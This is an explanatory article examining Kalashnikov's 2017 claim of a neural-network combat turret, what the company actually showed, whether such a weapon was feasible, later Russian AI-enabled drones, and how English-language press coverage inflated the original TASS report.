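# Kalashnikov's 2017 neural-network gun and the debate over killer robots

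## What did Kalashnikov announce in 2017, and what did it show?

Kalashnikov, the Russian arms maker best known for the AK-47 rifle, is part of the state conglomerate Rostec. On 5 July 2017 the Russian state news agency TASS reported that the company had developed a "fully automated combat module", a gun turret that used neural networks to identify targets and make decisions. Kalashnikov brought a turret matching this description to an arms fair near Moscow that August, and in 2018 it released a video of a gun station firing under the control of what it called combat artificial intelligence. For years, newspapers, campaigners and analysts cited the 2017 announcement as a sign that "killer robots" were arriving.

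The announcement was a few sentences long, and its meaning depends mainly on the words "automated" and "decisions". Some background on gun turrets and neural networks makes it easier to see how much those words leave unspecified.

### Turrets, networks and triggers

"Combat module" is the Russian trade term for a gun turret with sensors and controls that a buyer can mount on a vehicle, a boat or a fixed post. An ordinary one needs no artificial intelligence. *32G01*, a product page from the Russian state arms exporter Rosoboronexport, describes a module with a 12.7 mm machine gun on a turntable, a sighting unit, drives that point the gun and an ammunition feed. The operator sits at a separate workstation. Kalashnikov had unveiled a similar turret, the MBDU, in 2015, and its third version had an upgraded target-tracking device, according to Army Recognition's *Kalashnikov Group upgrades its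 MBDU weapon station* (2016). Target tracking was therefore not the new part of the 2017 claim.

The new part was the neural network, which is software that learns from examples to sort inputs. C4ISRNET's *Russia prepares for a future of making autonomous weapons* (2018) gives the example of developers training a program on parts of pictures that are street signs and parts that are not, until it can tell them apart. For a gun sight, the categories might be person, vehicle and animal. The network labels something in the camera image. Whether that label leads to a shot depends on how the designers have connected the software to the rest of the turret.

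Attacking a target takes three steps: detecting an object, classifying it as a possible target, and firing. The first two make up target recognition, and a person can control any of the steps or none. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Campaigners and newspapers call it a "killer robot". The US Defense Department uses a similar test, according to CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, and asks whether the weapon itself can "select and engage targets". A drone that holds its lock on a target and steers towards it is not autonomous by that test if a human operator picked the target from the video feed beforehand.

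The same camera, neural network and gun could be set up to give a guard different degrees of control over firing. Suppose a turret guards a depot fence at night, and its software labels a shape on the camera as a person. The designers might have the software draw a box around the figure on a guard's screen, with the turret firing only if the guard presses the trigger. Or they might have it start a ten-second countdown, after which the turret fires unless the guard cancels. Or the guard might switch the turret on at dusk and leave, and it would fire at whatever the software labelled an intruder.

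The turret is a remote-controlled gun with a helpful display if a guard controls the trigger, but an autonomous weapon if nobody is there. The countdown version also meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, since the gun fires if the guard does nothing. People disagree about whether a short veto gives the guard "meaningful human control" over each use of force, the standard that campaigners and many states favour. A manufacturer could truthfully describe all of these turrets as able to identify targets.

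The example is plausible. According to Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns* (2017), officials of Russia's Strategic Missile Force said in 2014 that they would begin deploying armed sentry robots that could spot and shoot at intruders autonomously.

### The statement of 5 July 2017

The story began with TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* (2017), which consists of a headline, a subheading and four sentences. Two of the sentences quote Sofiya Ivanova, Kalashnikov's director for communications. She said the group "will unveil a range of products based on neural networks" in the near future and planned to demonstrate a "fully automated combat module featuring this technology" at Army-2017, the defence ministry's arms fair in late August.

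That is all TASS quoted directly from her. The quotation is a promise about an exhibition and contains nothing about targets, decisions or firing. The sentence that made the news is TASS's paraphrase, which says that the company had already developed the module and that neural networks "enable it to identify targets and make decisions". TASS attributed this to Ivanova as well, so she may have said something very similar. But TASS did not indicate what the decisions were about. Engineers routinely use "decision" for a program's choice to label a shape "person" rather than "vehicle", and the word also covers opening fire. "Fully automated" is no more precise, since it could describe the aiming and tracking as easily as the firing.

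TASS ended its report by calling a neural network "a quickly learning system" that works from both a preset algorithm and acquired experience. This describes neural networks in general, but because it comes directly after the announcement of a gun, a reader could easily picture a turret that learns on its own whom to shoot.

Sputnik, another state outlet, reported the news the same day in *Russia's Kalashnikov Concern Creates Combat Module Based on Neural Networks* (2017). It quoted the company's press service, speaking to reporters, in nearly the same words that TASS attributed to Ivanova. Kalashnikov most likely circulated a short prepared statement. Sputnik's quotation opens with a sentence missing from TASS, in which the company announced its "researches in the sphere related to neural networks". That makes the statement sound more like news of a research programme, with the turret as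 its first example.

Sputnik's version does not include the phrase about identifying targets and making decisions. Sputnik reasoned instead that a system equipped with neural networks could go beyond its algorithm and take "independent" decisions based on past experience. The quotation marks are Sputnik's, and it introduced the claim with "therefore", as an inference from what neural networks are. Only TASS attributed a claim about targets to the company, and neither agency quoted anyone making it.

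Within hours, Russian state broadcaster RT's *Kalashnikov develops fully automated neural network-based combat module* (2017) repeated the paraphrase in stronger words but added that it was unclear whether the module would open fire on its own or wait for a human to authorise it. Kalashnikov did not clear this up, and it had not answered Defense One's request for comment by the time Defense One published. Defense One described the company photograph that ran with the TASS story as showing a turret-mounted weapon that appeared to fire rounds of about 25 mm, roughly twice the calibre of a heavy machine gun.

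### The chief executive's interview and the arms fair

Kalashnikov's chief executive, Alexei Krivoruchko, next discussed the module in an interview with TASS on Saturday 19 August, three days before the fair opened. DefenseMirror's *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017) reproduced the relevant part. Krivoruchko confirmed that the company would present the module at Army-2017, but warned that "we cannot demonstrate openly everything". He said the technology "is used successfully" and the module "may be installed on any equipment". The company hoped to begin serial production the following year, he said.

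Krivoruchko's assurance of success is hard to test because he also warned that the public would not see everything. He did not say who was using the technology, or for what. His claim could have meant that a customer had the turret in service, or that the software recognised targets well on the company's own range. The secrecy may have been genuine, since arms makers do hold things back at public fairs, but it also meant that a modest display at Army-2017 would not count against the claim.

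Krivoruchko at first only expressed hope about production. Three days later, TASS's *Russian defense chief tests new neural network-based combat module* (2017) reported him as saying that the module "would go into serial production in 2018".

That Saturday, Krivoruchko also told TASS (2017) that a different Kalashnikov machine, a 20-tonne reconnaissance and strike robot, was still being assembled at the plant and would not appear at the fair. This robot is easy to confuse with the turret. So the company was willing to say when a product was not ready to show, and it treated the neural-network turret as ready.

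Army-2017 ran from 22 to 27 August, the same week that founders of robotics and AI companies published an open letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. On the first day, the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, toured Kalashnikov's pavilion. TASS reported that he "tested the combat module and the RPK-16 machine gun", and it now described the module, without attribution, as "capable of detecting targets and taking decisions".

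TASS did not explain what the test involved. It mentioned no target, firing range or shots, and said the module was in an exhibition pavilion, although the fair also used an airfield and a training ground. "Tested" therefore most probably means that the minister tried the controls.

The fullest public account of the turret came from Vladimir Dmitriev, Kalashnikov's deputy general director for marketing and sales. The Truth About Guns, an American firearms blog, posted a video of the demonstration and quoted him. The turret used a machine learning algorithm to identify potential targets, and then, Dmitriev said, "the neural network can make a decision on how to act". This direct quote from a named executive came close to TASS's paraphrase in July. It also went a little further, because "how to act" suggests that the network chooses what to do with a target as well as labelling it. But the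 action could be tracking the target, alerting an operator or firing.

The blog also quoted a line, without naming a speaker, saying that the turret "can be operated remotely by a human or independently". This is the most direct indication from 2017 that Kalashnikov was offering a mode with no operator. But the line doesn't specify what the turret does in that mode. A turret that scans a field and tracks what it finds is operating independently, even if it can fire only on a person's command. The claim that the system can identify and shoot targets "without any human intervention" is the blog's own interpretation, introduced with "In other words".

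Visitors to the pavilion could see a turret, and viewers of the video could watch a demonstration of it and hear a sales director describe its software. Neither TASS nor the blog described the turret firing at all. A demonstration of it firing live rounds without an operator would have mattered most, because Vice's *How Worried Should You Be About the AK-47 Company's New Killer Robots* (2017) had doubted before the fair that the weapon would be useful in combat.

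### The 2018 video and the name "Duet"

The turret disappeared from public view after the fair. In June 2018 Kalashnikov announced at an industry conference that it had developed some expertise in machine learning, which C4ISRNET reported as a sign that Russian arms makers were starting their own AI programmes. That seems an oddly modest claim from a company that had announced a finished neural-network weapon eleven months earlier. Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military robotics at the American research organisation CNA, wrote during the next year's fair that Kalashnikov had "tried to unveil" neural-network modules in 2017 and that no follow-up information had appeared until that week (*Russia Is Giving the World a Preview*, 2018).

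At Army-2018, the company showed a network of weapons. As Bendett described it, a neural network was supposed to pass targets to an armed ground robot called Soratnik and to several machine-gun modules with "an intelligent target identification system". After "target confirmation", the system would send the coordinates to the guns, assault boats and special forces. Bendett does not specify whether a person or the software confirmed the targets.

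People often link a later video to the 2017 announcement. The company's description of the video, published by Army Recognition, is far more explicit than anything from the year before. It says the station can perform its tasks without a human operator, under the control of "combat artificial intelligence". The software detects, recognises and ranks targets, directs the tracking and "makes a decision about opening fire". In the mode shown in the video, the station scans a sector, picks out threatening objects, labels each as a person or a machine, works out how many shots it needs and fires. The company also described a mode in which an operator runs the gun and the software only finds, highlights and tracks targets. Kalashnikov was now claiming both kinds of turret from the depot fence example, one with a guard controlling the trigger and one with no guard present.

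Military.com hosted the video under the title *AI Machine Gun Destroys Targets on its Own* and described it as live fire under AI control. So the company eventually released footage that it presented as a gun firing without an operator. Such footage can show that the gun fired, but not whether someone off camera gave the order or how many attempts came before the one on film.

None of these postings of the video is dated, but it probably dates from early October 2018, more than a year after the TASS report. Army Recognition illustrated its text with a picture taken at Army-2018, so that article appeared no earlier than August of that year. Russia Beyond's *Russian AI robots and acoustic military tech* (2018), dated 24 October, reported that Kalashnikov had unveiled an AI-controlled turret in early October. Like the video text, it describes several turrets linked to guard a perimeter, the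 ability to tell animals from people, and the removal of human fatigue and loss of vigilance.

It is less certain that the module was called "Duet". Báo Nghệ An's *Russian Kalashnikov Concern Introduces Combat Module Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Vietnamese newspaper's reprint of a Sputnik story, summarises the same company description and includes a picture captioned as the "Duet" combat module. The name appears only in that caption, and Russia Beyond and Army Recognition do not use it. An editor may have used a file picture.

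This turret may be related to the one announced in 2017. Krivoruchko had said that the module would fit any equipment, and the company wrote in 2018 that its artificial intelligence was "compatible with all combat modules of the Kalashnikov Group". Both remarks make most sense if the product was software that Kalashnikov could add to whichever turret a customer wanted. If so, the video may show a later version of the software that the company announced in 2017.

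The hardware looks different, though. The turret in the video story carried a 12.7 mm machine gun, while the weapon in the July 2017 photograph appeared to be about 25 mm. This mismatch is suggestive but not conclusive, because the 25 mm figure is Defense One's estimate from a picture that may not have shown the turret that went to the fair. The company's 2018 description doesn't mention the earlier module, which is stronger evidence that the two are different. It is safest to treat them as separate products that may share software, and not to use the video as evidence of what Kalashnikov had in 2017.

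Krivoruchko said the 2017 module would go into serial production in 2018, but in late October of that year Russia Beyond reported that Kalashnikov was still testing its AI turret. It also reported that an operator could switch off the AI and take over by hand, and that, if the tests succeeded, the turret might become the first AI-controlled machine-gun tower to guard Russian military units and important state facilities.

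## Could the weapon do what was claimed?

The weapon could probably do part of what was claimed. By 2017 Kalashnikov could plausibly have built a turret whose software recognised people and vehicles, and connecting that software to the trigger would have been easier. Picking out lawful targets in a real fight is much harder, and nothing the company said or showed in 2017 or 2018 indicates that the turret could do it. The publicity also suggested that the gun would keep learning after it left the factory, but the evidence for that is even weaker.

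### Recognising people and pulling the trigger

Image recognition was already common in 2017. Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University told Vice that July that neural networks "have been trained to identify categories of things, including faces". Russia contributed relatively little to the research. Chatham House, a London research institute, reported in its 2021 study of Russian military technology that US researchers had published 42 times as many papers on computer vision as Russian researchers between 2010 and 2018. But the methods were openly published, so a gunmaker did not need to invent its own.

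Suitable pictures were harder to get. Gregory Allen explained in a 2022 commentary for CSIS, a Washington think tank, that a neural network needs training examples that closely resemble what it will have to recognize, and that an army gets few chances to photograph its enemy's equipment. Kalashnikov could have trained a decent detector of people near fences by filming its own staff walking past one in rain, snow and darkness, but thousands of pictures of enemy soldiers lying in cover would have been harder to collect. The claim is therefore believable for a gun at a guard post but doubtful for one on a front line.

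A weapon doesn't need a neural network to fire without an operator. Allen gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the late 1980s that circles for hours, searches for enemy radar emissions and attacks the source. Nadibaidze (2022) points out in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* that the Soviet Union was developing automatic air defence systems during the Cold War. A radar signal or an aircraft is far easier to tell from its surroundings than a hostile person is, so these precedents show only that engineers had long known how to automate firing.

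Peter W. Singer, who wrote *Wired for War*, a book on military robotics, was more dismissive. He told Vice that Kalashnikov was "without a doubt" working on more autonomous systems, but that this one was "without a doubt not" fully autonomous. He also warned that the definition of AI is fluid, especially across languages.

The warning about language is well founded. Nadibaidze notes that people in Russia and abroad often confuse automation, autonomy and AI, and she uses "automated" for a system that only follows a preprogrammed script, a lower level than "autonomous". Singer's flat denial is harder to accept, because he offered no evidence about the turret, which had not yet gone on show. If "fully autonomous" means a robot that can cope with a battle on its own, he was surely right. But a crude turret that chose its own targets and fired at them would count as autonomous under the US Defense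 Department's test, even if it performed very badly.

### Choosing whom to shoot

In his main objection, Lin asked of the network, "What exactly is it learning to do?" He said the answer could be as simple as recognising humans or as complicated as recognising an armed adversary. A commander who switches on a turret needs to know what it will fire at. Lin argued that if the weapon's behaviour is unreliable or unpredictable, people lose much of their meaningful control over it, and it is of little use except to someone willing to fire at anything in reach.

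That exception is plausible for a sentry gun. The commander of a fenced missile site may assume that anyone inside the wire at night is an intruder, although it could be a lost villager or a guard taking a short cut. The assumption does not hold on a battlefield. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, and on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The labels in the company's 2018 description on Army Recognition, person or machine, are not enough to determine whether firing is lawful.

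Even software that could tell attackers from bystanders fairly well would be dangerous if most of the people in view were bystanders. If 1,000 people pass a checkpoint and 10 of them are attackers, software that detects 95 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else would flag nine or ten attackers and about twenty bystanders. A guard who looked at the screen before firing could catch many of those errors, but a turret firing without a guard's check would shoot all of the flagged bystanders.

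To judge the module's accuracy, outsiders would need trial results showing how many people and vehicles passed in front of it, in what light and at what range, and how often the software misidentified them. Kalashnikov's 2017 announcements and its 2018 description of the module contain no such figures.

In 2018 the Russian army sent another robot, the Uran-9, on its first combat mission, in Syria. The Uran-9 is an armoured vehicle the size of a small tank. According to Chatham House, it repeatedly lost communications and failed to fire effectively on the move. It had a human operator, so these faults in its radio link and gunnery provide little evidence about Kalashnikov's software. They still give some reason for caution, because they show that a weapon that looks finished at an arms fair can perform poorly at basic tasks in the field.

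### Learning in the field

In July 2017 TASS described neural networks in general as quick learners, and by August DefenseMirror had listed learning as one of the module's own abilities. Kalashnikov came closer to a direct claim in 2018, when it wrote that the AI in its gun station "can be trained in the process". Russia Beyond reported this as an ability to "learn and develop during the course of its operation".

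A network that sorts images usually learns from corrections that people supply. During training, if it labels a picture "vehicle" and the correct label is "person", the program adjusts its internal settings. A turret in a field gets no such correction. If it fires at a man it has labelled an intruder, the shot does not reveal whether he was a farmer. Software that treated its own guesses as correct answers could become more confident in its mistakes.

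A simpler version would work, in which engineers collect recordings from turrets in service, have people label them, retrain the network and install the update. Kalashnikov may have meant no more than this. Five years later, an unnamed military source described a similar plan to the news agency RIA Novosti, saying that Russian reconnaissance drones would receive a digital catalogue of images of NATO equipment. Allen, who quotes the interview in the CSIS commentary, took it as a sign of serious intent. But people would prepare the catalogue before the mission, and the source still spoke of the plan in the future tense.

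### What became of the module

There is a reasonable case for giving Kalashnikov the benefit of the doubt. The separate parts existed, arms makers rarely publish error rates, and the chief executive had said in advance that the company could not show everything openly. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021), written for an Estonian think tank, also warns against dismissing such exhibits as a "Potemkin village", as some Western observers had done. It reports that Russian forces had made considerable progress with unmanned systems over ten years and had tried them out in Ukraine and Syria. It also describes a Russian approach to innovation that tolerates risk and failure. A company in that culture might well exhibit a rough prototype and improve it later.

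Secrecy can explain the missing test results. It doesn't explain as well why a product due to enter serial production in 2018 faded from view, since Kalashnikov presumably wanted customers for it. In late October 2018, Russia Beyond was still describing a Kalashnikov AI turret as something Russian forces would receive soon. Neither Nadibaidze's survey nor the Chatham House chapter on military AI mentions a contract for the 2017 module, a delivery or any use in combat. Both could have missed a small secret order to guard a missile base. Still, the most likely explanation is that the promised serial production did not happen, at least not on schedule.

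More is known about Soratnik, the armed ground robot that Kalashnikov showed with its machine-gun modules in 2018. Nadibaidze, relying on Russian press reports, writes that it has neural networks and the potential for an autonomous mode. Interfax's *Kalashnikov to present new models of combat robots at Army 2019* (2019) gives more ordinary details, namely a remote-control range of up to 10 kilometres and tests in the cold and alongside infantry.

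Two chapters of the Chatham House study give different accounts of how far Soratnik got. The chapter on AI describes it as a demonstrator that Russia did not mass-produce, while the chapter on unmanned systems lists it among robots that Russian firms had "manufactured, tested and fielded" by 2021. "Fielded" probably includes trials here, because the same list contains Kungas, a swarm concept according to the accompanying table.

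According to the AI chapter of the Chatham House study, all of Russia's drones and ground robots, apart from experimental prototypes, were under remote control in 2021, four years after Kalashnikov's claim. Nadibaidze came to much the same view in January 2022, but she cites the Chatham House study for it, so her view adds little independent evidence. She adds that it is difficult to judge from media reports and manufacturers' information what Russia has.

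Official statements did not clarify what the weapon could do. According to Nadibaidze, the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said in 2021 that Russia had begun producing robots that could fight autonomously, although Russian diplomats had been telling the UN that such weapons did not yet exist. Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at Kalashnikov's parent group Rostec, had been more cautious in 2019. He suggested that many Rostec weapons in development could select a target, but that "much still depends on the human operator". That was probably a fair description of the group's progress eighteen months after the module went on show.

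### The drone in Ukraine and the argument from silence

In 2022, the 2017 announcement resurfaced as evidence in an argument about a different weapon, the KUB-BLA drone. The KUB-BLA, made by Kalashnikov's subsidiary ZALA Aero, is a loitering munition, which circles over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. That March, the magazine WIRED ran a story about the drone, which Russia was using in Ukraine. According to WIRED, the maker claimed that the drone could identify targets with AI, but it was unclear whether it had done so in Ukraine. Allen complained in the CSIS commentary that other outlets repeated the story without that caution.

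Allen thought WIRED had read too much into two press releases. One advertised ZALA's image-recognition software to industrial and agricultural customers and never mentioned the KUB-BLA. The other, from 2019, said the drone's target coordinates could be entered by hand or acquired from its camera image. The second method doesn't require AI, since an operator can pick the target on a video screen. A Rostec executive had compared the KUB-BLA to an Israeli drone, the Orbiter 1K, whose operators pick targets this way.

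Allen also argued that if the KUB-BLA drone could choose its own targets, Kalashnikov would hardly have left that out of its advertising. The company had talked openly about its neural-network module in the past, and it was promoting the KUB-BLA heavily in Russia and abroad.

How much Kalashnikov's silence matters depends on how likely the company would be to conceal AI targeting if the drone had it. Someone might start with a 30 per cent chance that the drone had AI targeting, and assume that the company would not falsely claim the feature. The silence would then lower the chance to about 8 per cent if Kalashnikov would conceal real AI targeting one time in five, but only to about 23 per cent if wartime secrecy would lead it to do so seven times in ten.

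The lower figure seems more accurate. Kalashnikov advertised another of its drones, the Lancet, as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target", even though Russian forces had used it in Syria by remote control. The company had no obvious reason to promote autonomy in one drone and hide it in another. Allen's conclusion later gained some support from *Умный охотник* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, which reported that early versions of the KUB worked strictly to assigned coordinates. Its reporter was praising a newer model, though, and had some reason to make the old one look primitive.

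Allen used the 2017 announcement as evidence of how Kalashnikov talks about its products. His inference would hold even if the module had never functioned, so it is not evidence that the module worked. He described the company as "seeking to develop" the module, which is more cautious than the TASS report that it had already developed one. His reasoning even counts against the module, because a company that advertised so freely would probably have announced serial production if it had begun.

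### Kalashnikov's AI in 2026

Allen expected jamming to push Russia towards more autonomy, since an operator can't control a drone after losing the link to it. By 2026 Kalashnikov was advertising AI in a descendant of the KUB-BLA. Its chief executive, Alan Lushnikov, said that the new KUB-10ME had a range of more than 100 kilometres and a seeker "with elements of AI", and that deliveries to the army had begun, according to an August report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, *В зоне СВО появится новый боеприпас «Куб-10МЭ» с искусственным интеллектом*. A seeker guides a weapon onto its target, and "elements of AI" could mean that it holds its lock on a vehicle that an operator has chosen, or that it finds the vehicle unaided.

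Russian accounts differ on whether the modernised KUB drones are autonomous. Российская газета wrote that they have a "free hunter" mode, in which the drone searches an assigned area and immediately destroys a target it finds. That would make it an autonomous weapon. But Yuri Knutov, a historian of Russia's air defence forces, said in Говорит Москва's *Военный эксперт не увидел рисков при внедрении элементов ИИ в боеприпасы* that Russian operators always confirm the targets the AI finds.

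Knutov's assurance matches a long-standing official line. Samuel Bendett, the specialist in Russian robotics, told C4ISRNET in 2018 that Russia's position at the UN was that "there will be a man in the decision-making loop". A commentator in Moscow might repeat that whether or not it was true of this drone. But Российская газета partly supports him, since it also describes an operator who controls the drones through a relay aircraft and receives pictures from their seekers almost until impact. Perhaps the hunting mode is meant for when jamming cuts the link. None of these accounts documents a strike, a test or a captured drone, so they don't establish whether any KUB has chosen its own target in Ukraine.

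AI has been slower to reach rifles. In August 2026 Kalashnikov was still developing a "smart sight" to recognise, identify and track targets, including small drones (Lenta.ru, *В России разработают «умный прицел» с ИИ*, 2026). The company's engineers were trying to make the sight faster and lighter. On 2 November Lushnikov told reporters that AI "is used everywhere" (Ushakova, *Глава «Калашникова» пообещал внедрить ИИ в автомат*, 2026). He added that it already helps to control automated equipment and process data (Кондратьева, *Лушников пообещал, что технология ИИ будет даже в автомате*, 2026). He said it was not yet in the assault rifle but would be.

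This does not prove the 2017 turret was a bluff. A rifle sight has to be light and run on a small battery, whereas a turret on a vehicle can use a heavier computer and a bigger power supply.

The KUB-10ME does not show that the old claim was true either, even if its seeker works as advertised. It is a different weapon and nine years newer. Its designers could use better networks and chips, and the war in Ukraine had given Russia a chance to collect the battlefield images that Allen thought such projects mainly lacked. Evidence about the turret would have to come from 2017, in the form of a trial record, a customer's acceptance report, or an unedited recording of the gun choosing targets and firing with nobody at the controls.

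## How did the press report the claim?

Most English-language outlets reported a stronger claim than TASS had. TASS wrote that neural networks enabled one combat module to "identify targets and make decisions". Within about two weeks, other outlets were describing guns that killed on their own and a whole range of fighting robots. Few did any new reporting. Defense One and Vice asked Kalashnikov for comment and got no answer. The rest worked mainly from TASS's four sentences, some company pictures and one another's articles, so the number of articles is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence.

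### From "make decisions" to "kill"

The Russian state broadcaster RT made the first additions, writing that the module could "identify targets, learn and make decisions on its own". TASS had not written "on its own", and it had mentioned learning only in its general description of neural networks. In a story about a gun, "on its own" suggests that no person is involved in the shooting, though the phrase would be harmless in a story about photo-sorting software, since any such program labels pictures on its own. DefenseMirror was still using RT's phrase almost unchanged in late August.

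In *Kalashnikov's New Product Line Includes Automated Combat Module* (2017), the American firearms site Bearing Arms changed TASS's description of a neural network from "a quickly learning system" to "an independent learning system".

The biggest change to the claim came the week after the announcement, when Defense One wrote that the module could "identify and shoot at its targets" and attributed this to what Kalashnikov's spokeswoman, Ivanova, had told TASS. TASS did not mention shooting in its report. Defense One had presented an inference as the company's statement, though the inference was reasonable, since a gun that makes decisions presumably makes some about when to fire. Defense One quoted the TASS phrase accurately in its next paragraph, so an attentive reader could have spotted the difference.

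*The Company Behind The AK-47 Is Developing An Autonomous Gun System*, published by the American military news site Task & Purpose, drew on both TASS and Defense One. It opened with "robot guns that learn and kill all on their own". It then quoted TASS's words about targets and decisions and added "independently of a human operator" outside the quotation marks, so most readers would take the whole sentence as Kalashnikov's claim.

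In *AK-47 maker fields robotic, AI gun system for Russians*, Washington Examiner columnist Bedard wrote that the gun would use AI to "size up targets" and then shoot. His next sentence described a turret "operated by remote control". A turret with two modes could fit both descriptions, but Bedard did not mention modes or explain how to reconcile the two.

### One turret becomes a range of robots

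Ivanova had promised a "range of products based on neural networks" and, separately, one combat module. She did not say the other products would be weapons. VICE News merged the two promises and reported that Kalashnikov would launch "a range of autonomous combat drones".

VICE News probably worked from RT's article. It quoted Ivanova in RT's translation, which differs from TASS's English, and used the same passage as RT from a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. It left out RT's caveat that the module might wait for a human to authorise fire, and instead cautioned more vaguely that the technology raised "the possibility" of machines operating entirely independently.

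VICE News's word "drones" was also confusing, because many readers would picture aircraft, while the article described a robot with machine guns mounted on top. Israel Defense's *Kalashnikov Developed Autonomous Combat Robot* credited VICE News and copied its opening sentence, but changed "drones" to "vehicles". In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *Makers of AK-47 assault rifle develops killer AI machines* (2017) combined RT's wording about learning with VICE News's description of the pictures.

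GunsAmerica's *Russia Developing Artificial Intelligence-Controlled Combat Drones* (2017) named the Russian defence ministry as Kalashnikov's partner, which TASS had not done. It also described "early footage of a working model", a tank-like vehicle with an autocannon. The footage most likely showed some other vehicle, since none of the other outlets mentioned footage and the module had not yet gone on display.

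The technology magazine New Atlas went further still. *Kalashnikov’s new autonomous weapons and the “Terminator conundrum”* reported that the company "had developed a range of combat robots" and that Russia was about to demonstrate "actual autonomous combat robots". The picture captions were much more careful. One said that the autonomy was "yet to be demonstrated", and another that the weapons "seemingly still have human control capacities". The gallery of 15 images also included drones, several vehicles and a handgun-firing robot that a Russian politician had posted on Twitter months earlier. Readers could easily believe that Kalashnikov had announced a robot army, because all of these appeared under one headline.

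On 14 August the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), a Pentagon-funded service that collects technical information, reprinted three paragraphs of the New Atlas version on its website, in *Deployment of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence and the “Terminator Conundrum”* (2017). DSIAC kept the phrase "range of combat robots" but left out the careful captions and the passage in which New Atlas quoted Ivanova and admitted that it was unclear what the company had produced. It also kept the opening words "Earlier this month", which wrongly dated the announcement to August.

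DSIAC filed the item under "External Non-Government", so it was passing on a magazine article rather than giving a Pentagon assessment. A reader who found the text on a military site could easily miss that label.

### Cannon or machine gun?

TASS did not give the gun's calibre. Defense One estimated it at about 25 mm from a photograph, and Bedard repeated the estimate, adding that anti-aircraft guns use such rounds. But VICE News took the guns in the company's images to be machine guns from Kalashnikov's PK series. The standard PK fires a 7.62 mm rifle cartridge.

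The smaller calibre appeared again more than a year later in a Scientific American editorial, *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, which described a camera-equipped 7.62 mm machine gun that used a neural network to make "shoot/no-shoot" decisions. The editors gave no source for the calibre or the phrase. The calibre probably came from pictures of the PK guns or from an article about them. The phrase is harder to trace because, although it is in quotation marks, it does not appear in the statements that TASS and Sputnik published in July 2017. It also specifies what the network's decisions were about, which TASS had not done.

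The calibre matters because it suggests what the weapon was for. A 7.62 mm machine gun would suit a guard post facing people on foot, while a 25 mm cannon is heavy enough to use against light armoured vehicles. The simplest explanation for the conflicting reports is that Kalashnikov had released pictures of several products and reporters identified different ones as the module. Or the company may have meant to fit the same software to both guns. Neither figure is reliable enough to treat as the module's calibre.

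Reports also differed on how far the work had got. TASS wrote that Kalashnikov "has developed" the module. Defense One wrote that the company "is building" it, and Scientific American that it "had begun development". Bedard's headline used "fields", a word for weapons that troops already have.

### Who kept the doubts?

RT strengthened TASS's wording but also raised the most important question, whether the gun would fire without permission. It kept the sentence about this when it expanded the article 35 minutes later, but most Western outlets that used the same material left it out.

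Defense One gave a different reason for caution, recalling a 2016 Sputnik report that Russian-made battle robots had won a victory in Syria. Small drones and armed ground robots had supposedly helped government forces kill 70 fighters in Latakia province. Aric Toler of the investigative group Bellingcat found that Sputnik had reworded a fake blog entry from a Russian social network. The case has no direct bearing on Kalashnikov's turret, but it shows how little a Russian state agency might check before reporting a success with military robots. Task & Purpose reduced the episode to a remark that such claims appeared "suspect", then argued in its next paragraph that Russian manufacturers "appear to be leapfrogging" American planners.

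Vice took nearly the opposite view. It quoted the doubts of Patrick Lin and Peter W. Singer and pointed out that Russia had been the slowest of the leading military powers to field sophisticated autonomous systems. The US Air Force had armed its Predator drones in 2001, while the Russian air force had yet to arm any of its few unmanned aircraft. This is good evidence against leapfrogging in general but weaker evidence about one turret, because a gun beside a fence is a much simpler machine than an armed aircraft.

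### Missiles, swarms and Putin's remark

Later in July the module became part of a bigger story about Russian AI weapons. On 20 July Boris Obnosov, the head of Russia's Tactical Missiles Corporation, said at an air show near Moscow that missiles that could change targets in flight were being developed but would need several more years. ictechs' *Russia Is Building a Missile That Makes Its Own Decisions* (2017), a blog repost credited to Newsweek, and Futurism's *Russia Is Building an AI-Powered Missile That Can Think for Itself* both covered his remarks without mentioning Kalashnikov.

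Other outlets put the two stories together. IBTimes UK's *Russia developing AI-powered cruise missile that can think, steer, and select targets* described the module as looking like "a sentry gun from the future", between passages on the missile and drone swarms. The three projects belonged to different companies and were at very different stages. Kalashnikov claimed its turret was finished, Obnosov said the missile was some years off, and the head of the drone maker Kronstadt had said it was too early to talk about swarms, except perhaps in secret programmes. A reader could mistake the three for a single advanced programme.

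The Next Web's *Russia is developing AI missiles to dominate the new arms race* (2017) also discussed the module alongside the missile, but was more sceptical. It warned of "AI-washing", the practice of marketing ordinary technology as AI, and explained that redirecting a missile in flight does not require AI. It was less consistent about Kalashnikov, reporting that the company was developing "a completely autonomous weapons system" but later saying that Russia was not building "completely autonomous terminator bots".

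The Next Web had dropped most of this caution by 17 September, when it published another article, *Weaponized AI ushers in the Terminator era* (2017). The article described Kalashnikov's "line of robot soldiers" and declared that "The Terminator is already here". Kalashnikov had shown its turret at the arms fair by then, but the article included no details from the fair. It linked the supposed robot soldiers to the August open letter and to Vladimir Putin's remark to students on 1 September that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

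Plenty of coverage of the same events did not mention the module. The War Zone's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, a long article on Putin's remark and autonomous weapons, leaves it out, as does a mirrored copy of The Verge's *Putin says the nation that leads in AI ‘will be the ruler’*.

A mirrored copy of The Verge's *Elon Musk and AI leaders call for a ban on killer robots*, which covered the open letter in August, used a border turret from the South Korean company Dodaam Systems as its example rather than Kalashnikov's module. The Verge reported that the turret could technically identify and fire on targets by itself, but that human operators had to authorise any lethal shot. The turret was a better example because The Verge could tell readers both what the gun could do and who controlled the trigger.

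### The Terminator, the AK-47 and the Pentagon

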